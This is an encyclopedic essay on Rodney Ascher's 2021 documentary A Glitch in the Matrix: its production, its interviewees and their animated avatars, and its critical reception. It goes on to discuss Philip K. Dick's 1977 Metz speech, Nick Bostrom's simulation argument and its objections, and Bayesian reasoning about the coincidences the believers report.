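# A Glitch in the Matrix (2021): Rodney Ascher's Documentary and Belief in Simulated Worlds

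## How the film was made, what it shows and how critics received it

*A Glitch in the Matrix* is a 2021 American documentary by Rodney Ascher about people who believe that the world we experience is a computer simulation, a claim philosophers call the simulation hypothesis. Ascher and most of his reviewers speak of "simulation theory", a looser popular name for any belief that the world is simulated. In *Rodney Ascher Burns Simulation Theory into Our Synapses*, Ross Simonini asked him to define it. Ascher described a digital world with the real one "out there" somewhere, and added that ours might be a simulation inside another simulation.

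The title refers to *The Matrix* (1999), an action film by the Wachowskis in which machines keep people in vats and draw power from their bodies while a convincing artificial world occupies their minds. People who suspect that something similar is true use "glitch" to mean an odd event or coincidence that they take to be a visible fault in the simulation.

Ascher had already made two features about people with unusual convictions or experiences. In *Room 237* (2012), obsessive viewers of Stanley Kubrick's *The Shining* explain the hidden meanings they find in it, including a confession that Kubrick helped to fake the Moon landing. *The Nightmare* (2015) is about sleep paralysis, in which people wake unable to move and sometimes have terrifying hallucinations. Ascher interviewed nobody who had worked on *The Shining* for the first film and no sleep scientists for the second. The idea for *A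 Glitch in the Matrix* came from an interview for *The Nightmare*. Ascher recalled in BFI's *Is this the real life?* that one man thought his visions during paralysis were a look beyond the simulation. Ascher then began to notice the subject everywhere, including in newspaper articles and Elon Musk's public remarks.

### Finding the believers

Ascher began looking for participants through a public notice on the blog Boing Boing (2018), where he knew one of the editors. Published on 15 November 2018, it asked readers whether they believed they were living in a simulation and whether the belief had affected their lives. Ascher promised to rely almost entirely on first-person accounts and to make something "closer to a non-fiction Twilight Zone than an episode of Cosmos", that is, closer to uncanny television drama than to popular science. He collected replies through a Facebook group, an online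 document and email. In *Render Time*, he told the film-maker Penny Lane that he had interviewed about 20 people from a long list of stories and kept four.

Ascher interviewed people over Skype, starting in early 2019, about a year before the pandemic. He told Jason Gorber, of the Canadian magazine POV, that he mainly wanted to know where people had been in their lives when they began to believe and what had happened since. The interviews lasted from one hour to three or four. He told MEL Magazine that the less he talked, the better he was doing. He spoke to most of the main participants again during the pandemic but left those conversations out of the film.

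Because of how they were recruited, the four cannot show how common the belief is or what a typical believer is like. They answered a notice aimed at people whose lives the belief had affected, and Ascher chose them from the respondents for a balance of stories that approached the subject from several angles. All four are men. Ascher told BFI that most of the people who wrote to him were men too, whereas men and women had answered his call for *The Nightmare* in equal numbers. He did not know whether he had failed to reach women or whether the idea appeals more to men, and his sample cannot show which.

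### Eyewitnesses and experts

Ascher had planned to make another film without experts, but he changed his mind once Nick Bostrom agreed to take part. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" It argues that at least one of three propositions is true, only one of which is that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Bostrom treated a simulated world as only a possibility, and Ascher told Lane that it therefore made little sense to present him in the same way as people who had made up their minds.

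The film has two groups of speakers. The "eyewitnesses", Paul Gude, Alex LeVine, Jesse Orion and a man who goes by Brother Læo Mystwood, report personal experience of living in a simulation. The credits list the others under "expert testimony". They comment from outside the belief, and Ascher approached them because of something they had written or done. They include Bostrom; Erik Davis, a scholar of the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick; and Emily Pothast, an artist and writer who speaks about Plato and about the habit of treating some people as less important than others.

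The labels "eyewitness" and "expert" both need some care. "Eyewitness" suggests that there was something to see, which is in doubt. Ascher says that most of these men had a revelation, or went through a strange period, and decided on reflection that simulation theory explained it best, so they inferred the simulation from what they had experienced. "Expert" indicates a person's distance from the belief. Bostrom is an authority on a philosophical argument and Davis on a writer's life and work, so their presence does not mean that anyone on screen has checked the eyewitnesses' stories.

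Two speakers fit neither class. Jeremy Felts uses the screen name "I am a non-player character" on the discussion site Reddit. A non-player character, or NPC, is a video-game figure that the program controls, and the term is also used for a person thought to have no inner life. Ascher showed Felts's face but blurred his eyes to suggest the anonymity of Reddit. Joshua Cooke, who is in prison for murdering his adoptive parents in 2003, speaks by telephone. He had been obsessed with *The Matrix* but no longer believes that the world is simulated. Ascher told Lane that he could not decide whether this made Cooke an eyewitness or an expert.

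### How the avatars work

The eyewitnesses appear as computer-animated figures, including a lion in armour and a robotic version of the Egyptian god Anubis in a tuxedo. The A.V. Club's review, *The director of Room 237 cracks the code of simulation theory*, raised the question of whether this was meant to hide their identities. Ascher told BFI that it was a creative decision he made before interviewing anybody. He had watched his young son and his son's friends play the online game *Fortnite*, where children in the bodies of giant robot warriors chat about homework and snacks, and he wanted his interviews to feel like conversations with game characters on their day off.

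Ascher first considered a live filter, like Snapchat's, that would have changed each face during the call. But he was interviewing many more people than he would use, and designing a figure for each would have wasted time and money. So he recorded ordinary video calls instead and edited a rough cut. Chris Burnham, a comic-book artist who had worked on *Batman Incorporated*, watched the cut and drew a character for each man, and a small team turned the drawings into three-dimensional models. The animator Lorenzo Fonda then watched the original interviews alone in his apartment and acted them out in a motion-capture suit, which records the wearer's movements and transfers them to a digital figure.

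The rooms behind the figures are real. Ascher told Gorber that the animators begged him to replace one background, a dark corner with blinking Christmas lights. He kept it, and they added the same grainy video noise to the figure in front of it. In the re-enactments, the eyewitnesses' avatars play themselves, and the extras are ready-made characters that the team bought or downloaded from online catalogues. Ascher linked these extras to the idea of the NPC, telling Lane that film crews show extras less respect than they show leading actors.

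The viewer hears an eyewitness's own voice and sees his room, but the gestures are another man's. In *A Glitch in the Matrix*, an interview for the website Sci-Fi Bulletin, Paul Simpson suggested to Ascher that an animation could just as well work against what a speaker was saying. Ascher agreed, and said that any documentary carries the same danger. As a safeguard, he left the jump cuts in, so the animated figure visibly jumps wherever he removed a hesitation or a digression, although a smooth join would have been less trouble. This is candid about the editing, but viewers still cannot see the speaker's face and have to judge from his voice whether he is joking or distressed.

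Bostrom and Davis appear as themselves. Ascher played their Skype interviews on a friend's huge first-generation high-definition television and filmed the screen, which made them look like callers on the videophones of 1990s science fiction. He intended the believers to be inside cyberspace looking out and the experts to be reporting from a level outside it.

### The order of the film

Ascher first planned simply to cut back and forth between about six believers as they described how they became convinced and how their lives had changed. He told Simpson that the material soon became "hopelessly complicated". He and his co-editor, Rachel Tejada, sketched scenes of about three minutes, gave each a coloured note and arranged the notes into chapters. Finding the structure took perhaps six months. Because so much of the film is animation, they had to edit a rough version before the expensive work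 began, and less than two minutes of finished animation went unused.

The film runs for 108 minutes, in five chapters and an epilogue. It returns throughout to a speech that Dick gave at a science-fiction convention in Metz, France, in 1977, about his conviction that our reality is one of several. Ascher combines the speech with the interviews and re-enactments, archive footage of Musk and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, video-game recordings, and extracts from films such as *The Truman Show*, *Dark City* and *Total Recall*. A synthesised voice narrates. Cooke's account comes after roughly an hour of speculation by others. The closing credits run over a cave wall to the sound of a crackling fire, which Golden Globes' *Sundance 2021* (2021) interpreted as a comment on the human need for stories. The image also fits Plato's allegory of the cave, which several speakers mention and in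 which prisoners mistake shadows for the world.

### Release and reviews

Magnolia Pictures bought the worldwide rights in December 2020. The film premiered on 31 January 2021 in the Midnight section of the Sundance Film Festival, held largely online that year, and Magnolia released it in American cinemas and on demand on 5 February. It took a few thousand dollars in cinemas, which reflects the pandemic and the simultaneous online release as much as any lack of interest. Ascher's next feature, *Ghost Boy*, screened at the South by Southwest festival in 2025. It is about Martin Pistorius, a South African who lost the ability to walk or feed himself because of a childhood illness. The Film Stage's reviewer thought it shared something of the earlier film's perspective, that of a person locked in an endless loop.

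Reviews were on balance mildly favourable. Rotten Tomatoes counts 66 per cent of 104 reviews as positive, and Metacritic, which averages critics' marks, gives the film 62 out of 100 from 25 reviews. Audiences liked it less. Only 25 per cent of the public's ratings on Rotten Tomatoes are positive, though there are few of them.

Much of the disagreement concerned what Ascher leaves out. Leslie Felperin gave the film three stars out of five in the Guardian and missed "any kind of judgment or analysis of the subjects". Kyle Anderson, in Nerdist's *A GLITCH IN THE MATRIX Isn’t a Simulation, It’s Pure Nonsense*, complained that Ascher never questions his interviewees or counters their claims. He wanted a psychologist to explain why people might hold the belief, and a scientist or philosopher to explain why we are not in a simulation. In Engadget's *'A Glitch in the Matrix' and the obsession of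 simulation theory*, the critic also wished that Ascher had pushed the believers harder, but conceded that it might have been like arguing with a flat-earther. BFI's short notice, *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2021), objected to an "apolitical approach" that does not directly discuss mental health or the fact that all the believers are men.

Anderson's request for a psychologist is more reasonable than the request for a scientist. A scientist could hardly have refuted the claim that we live in a simulation, because any observation offered against it might itself be part of the simulation. Ascher told Simpson that the idea is in many ways unfalsifiable. The film is also not quite as one-sided as Anderson suggests, since its best-known expert does not say that we live in a simulation. But a psychologist who studies memory or coincidence could have discussed the eyewitnesses' stories without having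 to settle whether the universe is simulated.

Other critics thought the film was already about psychology. Bilge Ebiri of Vulture, whose review Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, saw its subject as "the many understandable reasons someone may think this". Chuck Bowen, in Slant Magazine's *A Glitch in the Matrix Compellingly Ponders If We’re Living in a*, argued that Ascher cares less about proving the idea than about the emotional need for it, because, like a religion, it gives meaning to a life that might otherwise seem to have none. The reviewer in Hyperallergic's *Does Humanity Live in a Simulated Reality?* wrote that the interviewees seem to have adopted their theories less because of the facts than because the theories made sense of a feeling of alienation. The same reviewer recalled that some viewers of *Room 237*, including Stephen King, had mistaken Ascher's restraint for agreement. The reviewer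 in The Austin Chronicle's *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2021) called the belief "the Matrix fallacy" but was relieved that Ascher did not simply write the believers off as smug idiots.

These readings are plausible, but the critics inferred the men's loneliness and need for meaning from what the men say about themselves, and nobody in the film tests that interpretation either.

Ascher defends his films as case studies. He told MEL Magazine that people had also criticised *The Nightmare* for its lack of sleep scientists, and that as a student he was always more fascinated by the case studies in psychology papers than by the experiments or conclusions. He wants audiences to see the world through somebody else's eyes. He is agnostic about the simulation hypothesis; when Simonini asked whether he believed it, he answered "probably not". In The Ringer's *What If It's All Just a Simulation?* he said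 that he was tempted to declare the theory false, but was not confident that he was the person to prove or debunk it.

This is a fair answer to critics who wanted a refutation, but a weaker one to those who wanted an explanation, because a case study in a psychology paper normally includes an interpretation by someone other than the patient. Such an interpretation once helped Ascher. He told The Ringer that he had sleep paralysis and thought the figure advancing on him was supernatural until he happened on an article about the condition. He said the article was a great relief and the paralysis never troubled him again.

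Ascher was more open about the consequences of the belief. He told BFI that he included Cooke because, after an hour of "navel gazing", he thought it important to draw attention to real dangers. He also said that anyone who takes the idea literally soon has to decide what it means about other people.

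## What Philip K. Dick claimed and what Nick Bostrom argued

The film contains several different ideas about simulated worlds, and people have to know which one is meant before they can take it literally. Dick reported visions and memories that persuaded him, at least some of the time, that someone had altered the world. Plato's cave and similar modern thought experiments show only that we cannot rule out deception. Bostrom reasoned from assumptions about future computers and did not appeal to any strange experience. Evidence for one of these ideas gives little or no support to the others, which is easy to forget because the film moves so freely between them.

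### Dick's experiences of 1974

Dick had been writing about false worlds for more than twenty years before anything similar seemed to happen to him. In February 1974 he was at home in Orange County, California, in pain after oral surgery, when a young woman from a pharmacy delivered his medicine. She wore a fish necklace and told him that the fish was a Christian symbol. Richard Doyle, who teaches Dick's work at Penn State, told Molinsky (2024) for the podcast *Imaginary Worlds* that a pink flash of light from the necklace seemed to blind Dick, and that he felt he suddenly remembered enormous amounts of information about the world.

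The visions went on for weeks. Dick saw ancient Rome superimposed on the streets of California and thought he was in telepathic contact with a first-century Christian named Thomas. He heard the radio telling him to die. He also heard a voice that gave practical advice, such as to switch from wine to beer. He recalled in 1979 that the voice made basic mistakes, such as calling his female dog "he".

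Dick always counted one episode involving his infant son as evidence. Erik Davis, the Dick scholar who appears in Ascher's film, wrote in *Philip K. Dick's Divine Interference* (Techgnosis, 1996) that Dick was listening to the Beatles' "Strawberry Fields Forever" when the pink light told him the boy was about to die. The playwright Victoria Stewart told Molinsky that a voice warned Dick in Greek. In both versions, a doctor then found a hernia and surgeons operated. The diagnosis does not establish how Dick knew. Davis specifies an inguinal hernia, which often shows as a lump in the groin, so a parent could have noticed something wrong without being able to name it.

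Dick spent the rest of his life trying to explain these events, mostly in a private journal of well over a million words that he called the *Exegesis*. He considered reincarnation, Soviet experiments on his brain, God, an artificial intelligence built by aliens, and the possibility that he had made it all up. His biographer Lawrence Sutin thought the most likely physical cause was temporal lobe epilepsy. The programmed world of the Metz speech was one of Dick's many theories, and Davis wrote that he "could never make up his mind".

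### What he said in Metz

Dick gave the speech on 24 September 1977, as the convention's guest of honour. His mysticism took the audience aback, according to *Philip K. Dick, a landmark conference*, a page by CNRS, the French research organisation that hosts a film of the speech. He began by warning that his subject might not exist. He said he had often written about counterfeit worlds and now understood why: some of his fiction was literally true. He named *The Man in the High Castle*, in which Germany and Japan have won the Second World War, and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*, in which the United States is a police state. In the passages that International Times reprinted, Dick said he had based both on "fragmentary, residual memories" of a "slave state world". He claimed to remember a different present life, not a past one.

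The speech is famous for Dick's next statement, that "we are living in a computer-programmed reality". He said our only clue comes when some variable changes and reality alters with it, and that we would then feel we were reliving the present, as in déjà vu.

That sentence does not appear in the longer essay that Dick prepared beforehand and later published under the same title. The nearest passage, in *If You Find This World Bad* (Dick, 1977), describes déjà vu as a clue that a variable in the past was "reprogrammed, as it were", and that another world branched off as a result. The words "as it were" make the computer sound more like a comparison than a literal machine.

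Dick set out the full theory in the essay. He imagined many worlds lying side by side, at right angles to ordinary time. A divine Programmer improves the present by changing the past, and plays against a "Dark Counterplayer" who is responsible for evil. Open Culture's *Hear Philip K. Dick’s Famous Metz Speech* observed that this imagery draws as much on chess or Taoism as on computer science. Dick called the harsher America Track A and suspected that he had died there in a police trap. He called our own world Track B, where changing a variable in the late 1940s had eventually brought down President Nixon. Track C was a peaceful garden world he believed he had visited for about six hours in February 1975. He admitted that he could not prove these claims or make them sound rational in the usual sense.

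It is hard to say exactly how much of this the audience heard, because the organisers had asked Dick to cut about twenty minutes, he suspected his interpreter was reading from a version with different cuts, and the film in circulation is edited. Dick later wrote that the speech "made no sense whatever", and Davis called it "confused and rambling".

The essay contradicts the simulation hypothesis in one respect. A simulated world needs a computer outside it, whereas Dick wrote that during his vision he perceived only the Programmer, and that nothing existed outside the Programmer. This is closer to pantheism, the belief that God and the universe are the same thing. But Dick also wondered whether we are real creatures on a manufactured stage set, which is much closer to *The Matrix*, and he did not settle the matter.

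His memories are poor evidence for either view. *Flow My Tears* came out in February 1974, and Dick began to "remember" its world in March. He speculated that he had not been allowed to remember until the book was published. It seems far more likely that Dick, who had visions for weeks, mistook a world he had invented for one he had lived in. His theory also implies that almost everyone else's memories have adjusted to the new reality, so their memories can't confirm or refute his.

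### Plato, Descartes and the brain in a vat

Plato thought that a prisoner could climb out of the cave and learn the truth, so his allegory is more about education than about doubt. René Descartes took doubt further in 1641, when he imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about the whole physical world. Modern philosophers often replace the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it the signals a body would normally supply.

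If the demon or the scientist did the job perfectly, the victim's experience would be exactly like ours, so no experience can rule the deception out. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that knowledge requires certainty, but it gives us no reason to think the deception is likely.

*The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) considers an infinite universe that contains a few brains in vats. Perhaps we should not put our chance of being one of them at zero, but as long as brains in skulls vastly outnumber them, we have no reason for serious doubt. Bostrom's argument starts from what we ordinarily believe about physics and technology rather than from doubt, and he claims that these beliefs give us reason to accept a surprising conclusion.

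*The Matrix* is a brain-in-a-vat story. Its hero has a body in a pod and can wake up in it. The people in Bostrom's simulations have no other bodies to wake up in, because the computer simulates their brains along with their surroundings.

### Three propositions and a formula

Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a civilisation that has acquired most of the technology that physical laws and limits on materials and energy allow. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, each of which would reproduce the whole mental history of humankind. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

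1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The first proposition could be true even if humanity is not about to die out. Humanity might stay near its present level for a long time before going extinct, or technological civilisation might collapse and leave small societies behind. The second would require advanced civilisations to develop in very similar ways. Almost all of their members would have to lose interest in ancestor-simulations, or almost all of their governments would have to enforce a ban on them.

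The reasoning behind the list is a matter of counting heads. Suppose that an average civilisation contains H people before it becomes posthuman, and that each ancestor-simulation contains H people too. Multiplying H by the average number of ancestor-simulations per civilisation gives the number of simulated people for every H unsimulated ones. H then cancels out, which leaves:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

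- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have members with the resources to do so.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

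Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each of these runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is 1,000, so there are a thousand people in simulated histories for every person in an original one. The simulated fraction of people, f_sim, is therefore 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

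Now suppose that f_P and f_I are both 0.001 and N_I is still a million. The product is 1, so f_sim is 0.5, and half of all people would be simulated even though both fractions are only one in a thousand. With a billion simulations per interested civilisation, f_sim would return to about 0.999. This is why Bostrom needs N_I to be extremely large, and why "almost no" has to mean a very small fraction. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true values.

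Cancelling H also requires simulated histories to have about as many people, on average, as original ones. In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a repair to the argument, *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*.

Someone can accept all of this and still reject the simulation hypothesis, because the first or second proposition may be the true one. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence "roughly evenly" between the three, or about one in three for the simulation hypothesis. In 2025 he gave it a "substantial probability" but declined to name a number, partly to avoid false precision. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which proposition is true but choose different ones, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

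The evidence that should change these probabilities is also quite unlike Dick's. If we learned that some technology destroys nearly every civilisation that develops it, the first proposition would become more likely and the other two less likely. If we began to run ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against the first two and would have to conclude that we are probably simulated. Bostrom's argument does not rely on glitches, and he is "very skeptical" of people who report them.

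### Whether simulated people would be conscious

Bostrom's argument depends on substrate-independence, the assumption that a computer running the right program would have conscious experience, as a brain does. If that assumption is false, a posthuman civilisation could run any number of ancestor-simulations and none of the simulated people would be conscious.

Bostrom assumes only that a computer would have experiences if it copied the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. This is a fairly weak version of the assumption, because it does not require a machine to be conscious whenever it behaves like a person. He takes it as given, while conceding that it is "not entirely uncontroversial".

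It has since become more controversial. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, the neuroscientist Anil Seth reviews the case against it and argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation alone may not be enough. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He allowed that chemicals smaller than a synapse matter to the mind, but held that they affect experience only by influencing the brain's computations. Someone with Seth's view would deny that their effect is limited in this way, and neither side has an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

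If Seth is right, anyone who is conscious can conclude that they are not in one of Bostrom's simulations. A person who gives substrate-independence a 50% chance, and otherwise follows Bostrom's 2003 three-way split, should give the simulation hypothesis about a one-in-six chance. The objection doesn't apply to *The Matrix*, because the people in its pods have living brains.

### The cost of a convincing world

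Bostrom estimated the number of operations needed to run an ancestor-simulation by multiplying 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds per year, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gave the result as roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is actually about ten times larger, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so even the corrected upper figure would take it less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

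Nearly all of the saving in computing power comes from leaving things out. The simulators could omit the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. If a person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. Bostrom also mentions simulations of a single mind surrounded by "shadow-people", though he is unsure how much computing power this would save.

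The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued on physical grounds in a 2025 paper that it is "(nearly) impossible that we live in a simulation". Processing information takes energy, so he calculated how much would be needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. Even the least demanding of the three would require an astronomically large amount of power.

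Bostrom replied that critics like Vazza miss the point because they assume a comprehensive simulation. He argued that the simulators need only produce what observers would notice, and that a superintelligent system could invent plausible readings for a neutrino detector without computing the particles. He added that the physics of the simulators' universe might allow much more powerful computers than ours does.

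The first part of the reply is good, though a little unfair to Vazza, who did consider something less than a full simulation. Their main disagreement is about whether simulators would have to compute the physics behind scientific measurements or could just fake the results. If faking is possible, Vazza's figures do not apply. But the simulators would have to keep millions of faked measurements consistent for centuries, and Bostrom's estimate, which is essentially the computing power needed to simulate the brains, does not account for that work separately. The simulators he describes may have enough spare capacity to do it, but nobody has shown how much they would need.

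### From a head count to a probability

Bostrom needs a further premise to get from the claim that almost everyone is simulated to the conclusion that you should think you are. He calls it a bland indifference principle. According to this principle, if you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are simulated, your confidence that you are simulated should be x.

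Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you know that 30 per cent of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should put your own chance of carrying it at 30 per cent, however much your life differs from other people's. He also argues that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins.

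The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in 2003 that no reading of the principle is both true and strong enough for Bostrom's purpose. Part of his case rests on externalism, the view that a person's evidence can depend on their surroundings as well as on how things seem to them. On this view, someone who really sees a tree has evidence unavailable to a simulated person with a matching experience, so the person who sees the tree need not be indifferent about which of the two they are.

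Bostrom replied in the same journal in 2005. He says in his FAQ that, unlike older sceptical arguments, his allows that our ordinary beliefs start out justified, because it gives specific reasons to revise them. Similarly, if you see a red wall, you are entitled to believe that it is red. If you then learn that nearly every wall in the building is white and lit by a red lamp, you should be much less sure, even if yours happens to be one of the few red ones. Bostrom's reply seems to me the stronger argument, but only for someone who has learned that simulated people are in the majority. A committed externalist can still say that seeing the tree counts for more than the statistic.

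Joe Rogan pressed a different objection when he interviewed Bostrom on his podcast in 2019. He suggested that we may be an early generation and that nobody has built the simulations yet. Bostrom accepts that this is possible. But if simulated people will eventually be in the great majority, and none of them can tell which generation they belong to, almost everyone who guesses "early" will be wrong.

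### Trusting evidence from inside a simulation

Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on physics, which relies on observations of the world around us. If that world is simulated, we may learn nothing from our observations about the universe that contains the computer, so the argument would seem to undermine its own evidence.

Bostrom replies that at least one of the three propositions is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not, our evidence about physics is sound and the original reasoning holds. If we are, we at least know that the underlying universe permits simulations and contains one, and he says that the third proposition is then true.

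The second half of this reply has a small gap. In the 2003 version, the third proposition concerns the fraction of all people who are simulated. Our being simulated would not show that most people are, because we could be in the only simulation anyone ever ran. The reply works if the third proposition says only that we live in a simulation, which is the conclusion most people care about. The reply also means that Bostrom can infer less about the simulators than his calculations might suggest, because a planet-sized computer that obeys our physics is a guide to their machines only if their physics resembles ours.

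## Whether coincidences and glitches are evidence of a simulation

Unlike Bostrom, Ascher's four eyewitnesses argue from their own experiences, so their case depends on what happened to them and how surprising those events would be in an unsimulated world.

### What the four men describe

Paul Gude comes from a very religious family. *'For some people, simulation theory is not a joke'* (Feldberg, 2021) mentions a pastor's son altered by a crisis of faith, who is evidently Gude. During a church service, he suddenly became convinced that nothing around him was real. According to the introduction to Lane's interview, the film shows him surrounded by blank white human forms as the building dissolves into a wireframe, the mesh of lines from which computer artists build a solid-looking object. The animators created this imagery to depict what Gude reports as a conviction, not as something he saw.

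Alex LeVine tells a story about a night in Mexico. According to the fan site Nerdophiles (2021), he drove drunk with some strangers and then escaped the federal police. Engadget does not name him but adds that there was a crash, and that he left without a serious injury or an arrest. LeVine concluded that "somebody's gotta be putting their hand on the scale" (quoted from the film in the Daily Grail's *Review: A Glitch in the Matrix*). He thinks an algorithm adjusts the probabilities because the world is a game and ought to be interesting. He is probably also the Harvard-educated engineer in Feldberg's article, who believes that the numbers support simulation theory after a string of events he could not explain.

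Brother Læo Mystwood, a pseudonym, is an ordained minister who keeps track of coincidences. He became convinced that he lives in a simulation after a session in a sensory-deprivation tank, where a person floats in darkness and near silence. Religion Dispatches' *Are We Living in a Simulation?* (2021) places the tank in "some guy's apartment" in New York. Mystwood's body came to feel like an illusion. Marceau writes in *A Glitch in the Matrix (Rodney Ascher, US)* that he realised he was made of code and belonged to some grander binary scheme.

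Jesse Orion spent years working part-time at the restaurant chain Chili's and playing video games, wondering why his life had no meaning or momentum. He argues by comparing games with everyday life. For example, he suggests that when celebrities behave out of character, players have taken control of them.

David Jenkins, reviewing the film for Little White Lies (2021), recounts another anecdote, in which a man thought of an orange fish, turned a corner and saw a sign with an orange fish on it. The story would suit Mystwood, but Jenkins does not say who told it.

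### Unlikely events and Bayes' rule

The same argument can be made from LeVine's escape and the orange fish: something very unlikely happened, and a designed world explains it better than chance does, so somebody designed the world.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this inference needs. In terms of odds, it can be written:

odds of a simulation after the report = odds before × (probability of the report in a simulation ÷ probability of the report outside one)

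If the report is equally likely in both kinds of world, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however unlikely the event was. Any five-card hand dealt from a shuffled pack had about one chance in 2.6 million of turning up. The hand is evidence of cheating only if a cheat would have been more likely to deal it.

So besides showing that his escape was improbable, LeVine needs a reason to think that simulators would have saved him. The kind of ancestor-simulation Bostrom describes would not give him one, because it would reproduce ordinary human history, with the usual share of car crashes and lucky survivors. Only a simulated game whose designers protect or entertain certain people would make his escape more likely.

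Suppose LeVine starts with a one-in-three chance that he is simulated, which is roughly Bostrom's figure from 2003. Suppose also that one simulated person in a thousand lives in a rigged game, and that rigging makes such an escape a hundred times more likely. On average, the escape is then about 1.1 times as likely for a simulated person as for an unsimulated one, so LeVine should raise his probability of being simulated from 33 per cent to about 35 per cent.

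If one simulated person in ten lived in a rigged game, the same escape would bring his estimate to about 84 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how often simulators rig their worlds, which he has to assume because he cannot learn it from the crash.

The escape also has more ordinary explanations. Engadget's reviewer suggested dumb luck and American privilege, and Nerdophiles called it a failure of the justice system. Both are common enough. Most people who crash a car survive, and a simulation isn't needed to explain how a foreigner gets away from the police.

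### How often one-in-a-million events happen

Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-million chance each day of an experience so odd that it seems to need an explanation. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, there would be about 8,200 such experiences a day, or about three million a year. Roughly one person in 35 would have one during an 80-year life.

Ascher advertised for people with a story to tell. If a hypothetical 10,000 people with an average age of 40 had seen his notice, about 145 of them would already have had a one-in-a-million experience, and he needed four. People with nothing to report had no reason to write, and anyone who had died in a crash like LeVine's could not. A film-maker who asks for astonishing stories will get them whether or not the world is simulated, so their presence in the film is no evidence either way.

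LeVine could correctly reply that from his own point of view nobody selected him, and that he was just there and lived. This is why his case needed the separate calculation above. But that reply doesn't apply to viewers, who heard about him only because his story was unusual.

A similar selection happens in one person's mind. Someone who has a hundred passing thoughts a day, each with a one in a thousand chance of matching something he sees soon afterwards, will have a striking match about every ten days. He will remember the match, such as the orange fish, and forget the other 999 thoughts. Someone who keeps track of coincidences will also find more of them. Ascher told The Ringer that his own habit of noticing simulation theory everywhere was like buying a new car and then seeing the same model all over town.

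Psychologists call the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random events apophenia. Original Cin's review applied the term to the film as well as to the interviewees, because Ascher so eagerly connects coincidences, drug experiences, religious awe and old science-fiction films. This is a little harsh on Ascher, but rapid cutting between similar images does make unrelated things look connected.

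### Convictions, tanks and video games

Gude, in church, and Mystwood, in the tank, both felt that they had perceived the truth directly. Neither experience involved a coincidence, so counting rare events does not explain them away.

A simulated person would have no special way of perceiving the simulation. If Bostrom is right about substrate-independence, being made of code would not feel like anything in particular. A sensory deprivation tank, however, removes most of the sensations people use to keep track of their bodies, so it is not surprising that a body would seem unreal in one. Marceau thought Mystwood's insight sounded much like the mindfulness practices that teach people to see themselves as part of a global system of energy.

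Near the end of the film, Gude, now in his mid-40s, offers a rival explanation of his own experience when he asks whether other people used to look robotic to him only "because of a problem with my brain". He also says he does not want to be locked into the idea that everything is fake if he believed it because it made human life easier to deal with. His reasoning is the most careful of any eyewitness's, because he treats the feeling of unreality as something that needs explaining and considers more than one cause.

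Gude is careful at the beginning, too. He recalls a college teacher in the early 1990s who told the class that people describe the body in terms of the best technology of their day, such as liquids when aqueducts were impressive and wires after the telegraph. The teacher then said that we now know the brain is a computer. Gude suggested that this was because the computer was our highest technology, but she replied that no, the brain *is* a computer. He applies the lesson to his own belief and asks future viewers to remember that "we're not dumb" and just don't have their tools.

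Gude's point weakens his evidence more than he seems to intend. If a person in another century would have explained the same experience by a demon or a dream, the experience is no better evidence for a computer simulation than for either of those. At most it suggests that something is wrong with appearances, and it would suggest the same if something were briefly wrong with the observer.

Orion's comparisons have a simpler problem. People design video games to resemble life, with jobs, quarrels, money and death, so life would resemble video games whether or not it was a simulation.

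### The Mandela effect

Ascher told Uproxx, in *Rodney Ascher On His Dark, Trippy New Doc*, that he had originally expected the film to collect the kind of "glitch in the matrix" stories that people post on Reddit, such as one about a man who thinks about his girlfriend, goes outside and finds her there. The finished film includes only a little of this material, most notably the Mandela effect.

The name "Mandela effect" comes from the many people who believed that Nelson Mandela had died in prison, long before his actual death on 5 December 2013. Cinema Scholars' *THE MANDELA EFFECT PHENOMENON* lists other examples, including "Jiffy" peanut butter, which is really called Jif, and a nonexistent film starring the comedian Sinbad as a genie. The best known concerns the Berenstain Bears, a family in American children's books, whom many readers remember as the Berenstein Bears. Believers infer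 that somebody changed the world and that their memories are left over from an earlier version. Ascher's narrator connects these memories with Dick, who claimed to remember a different present.

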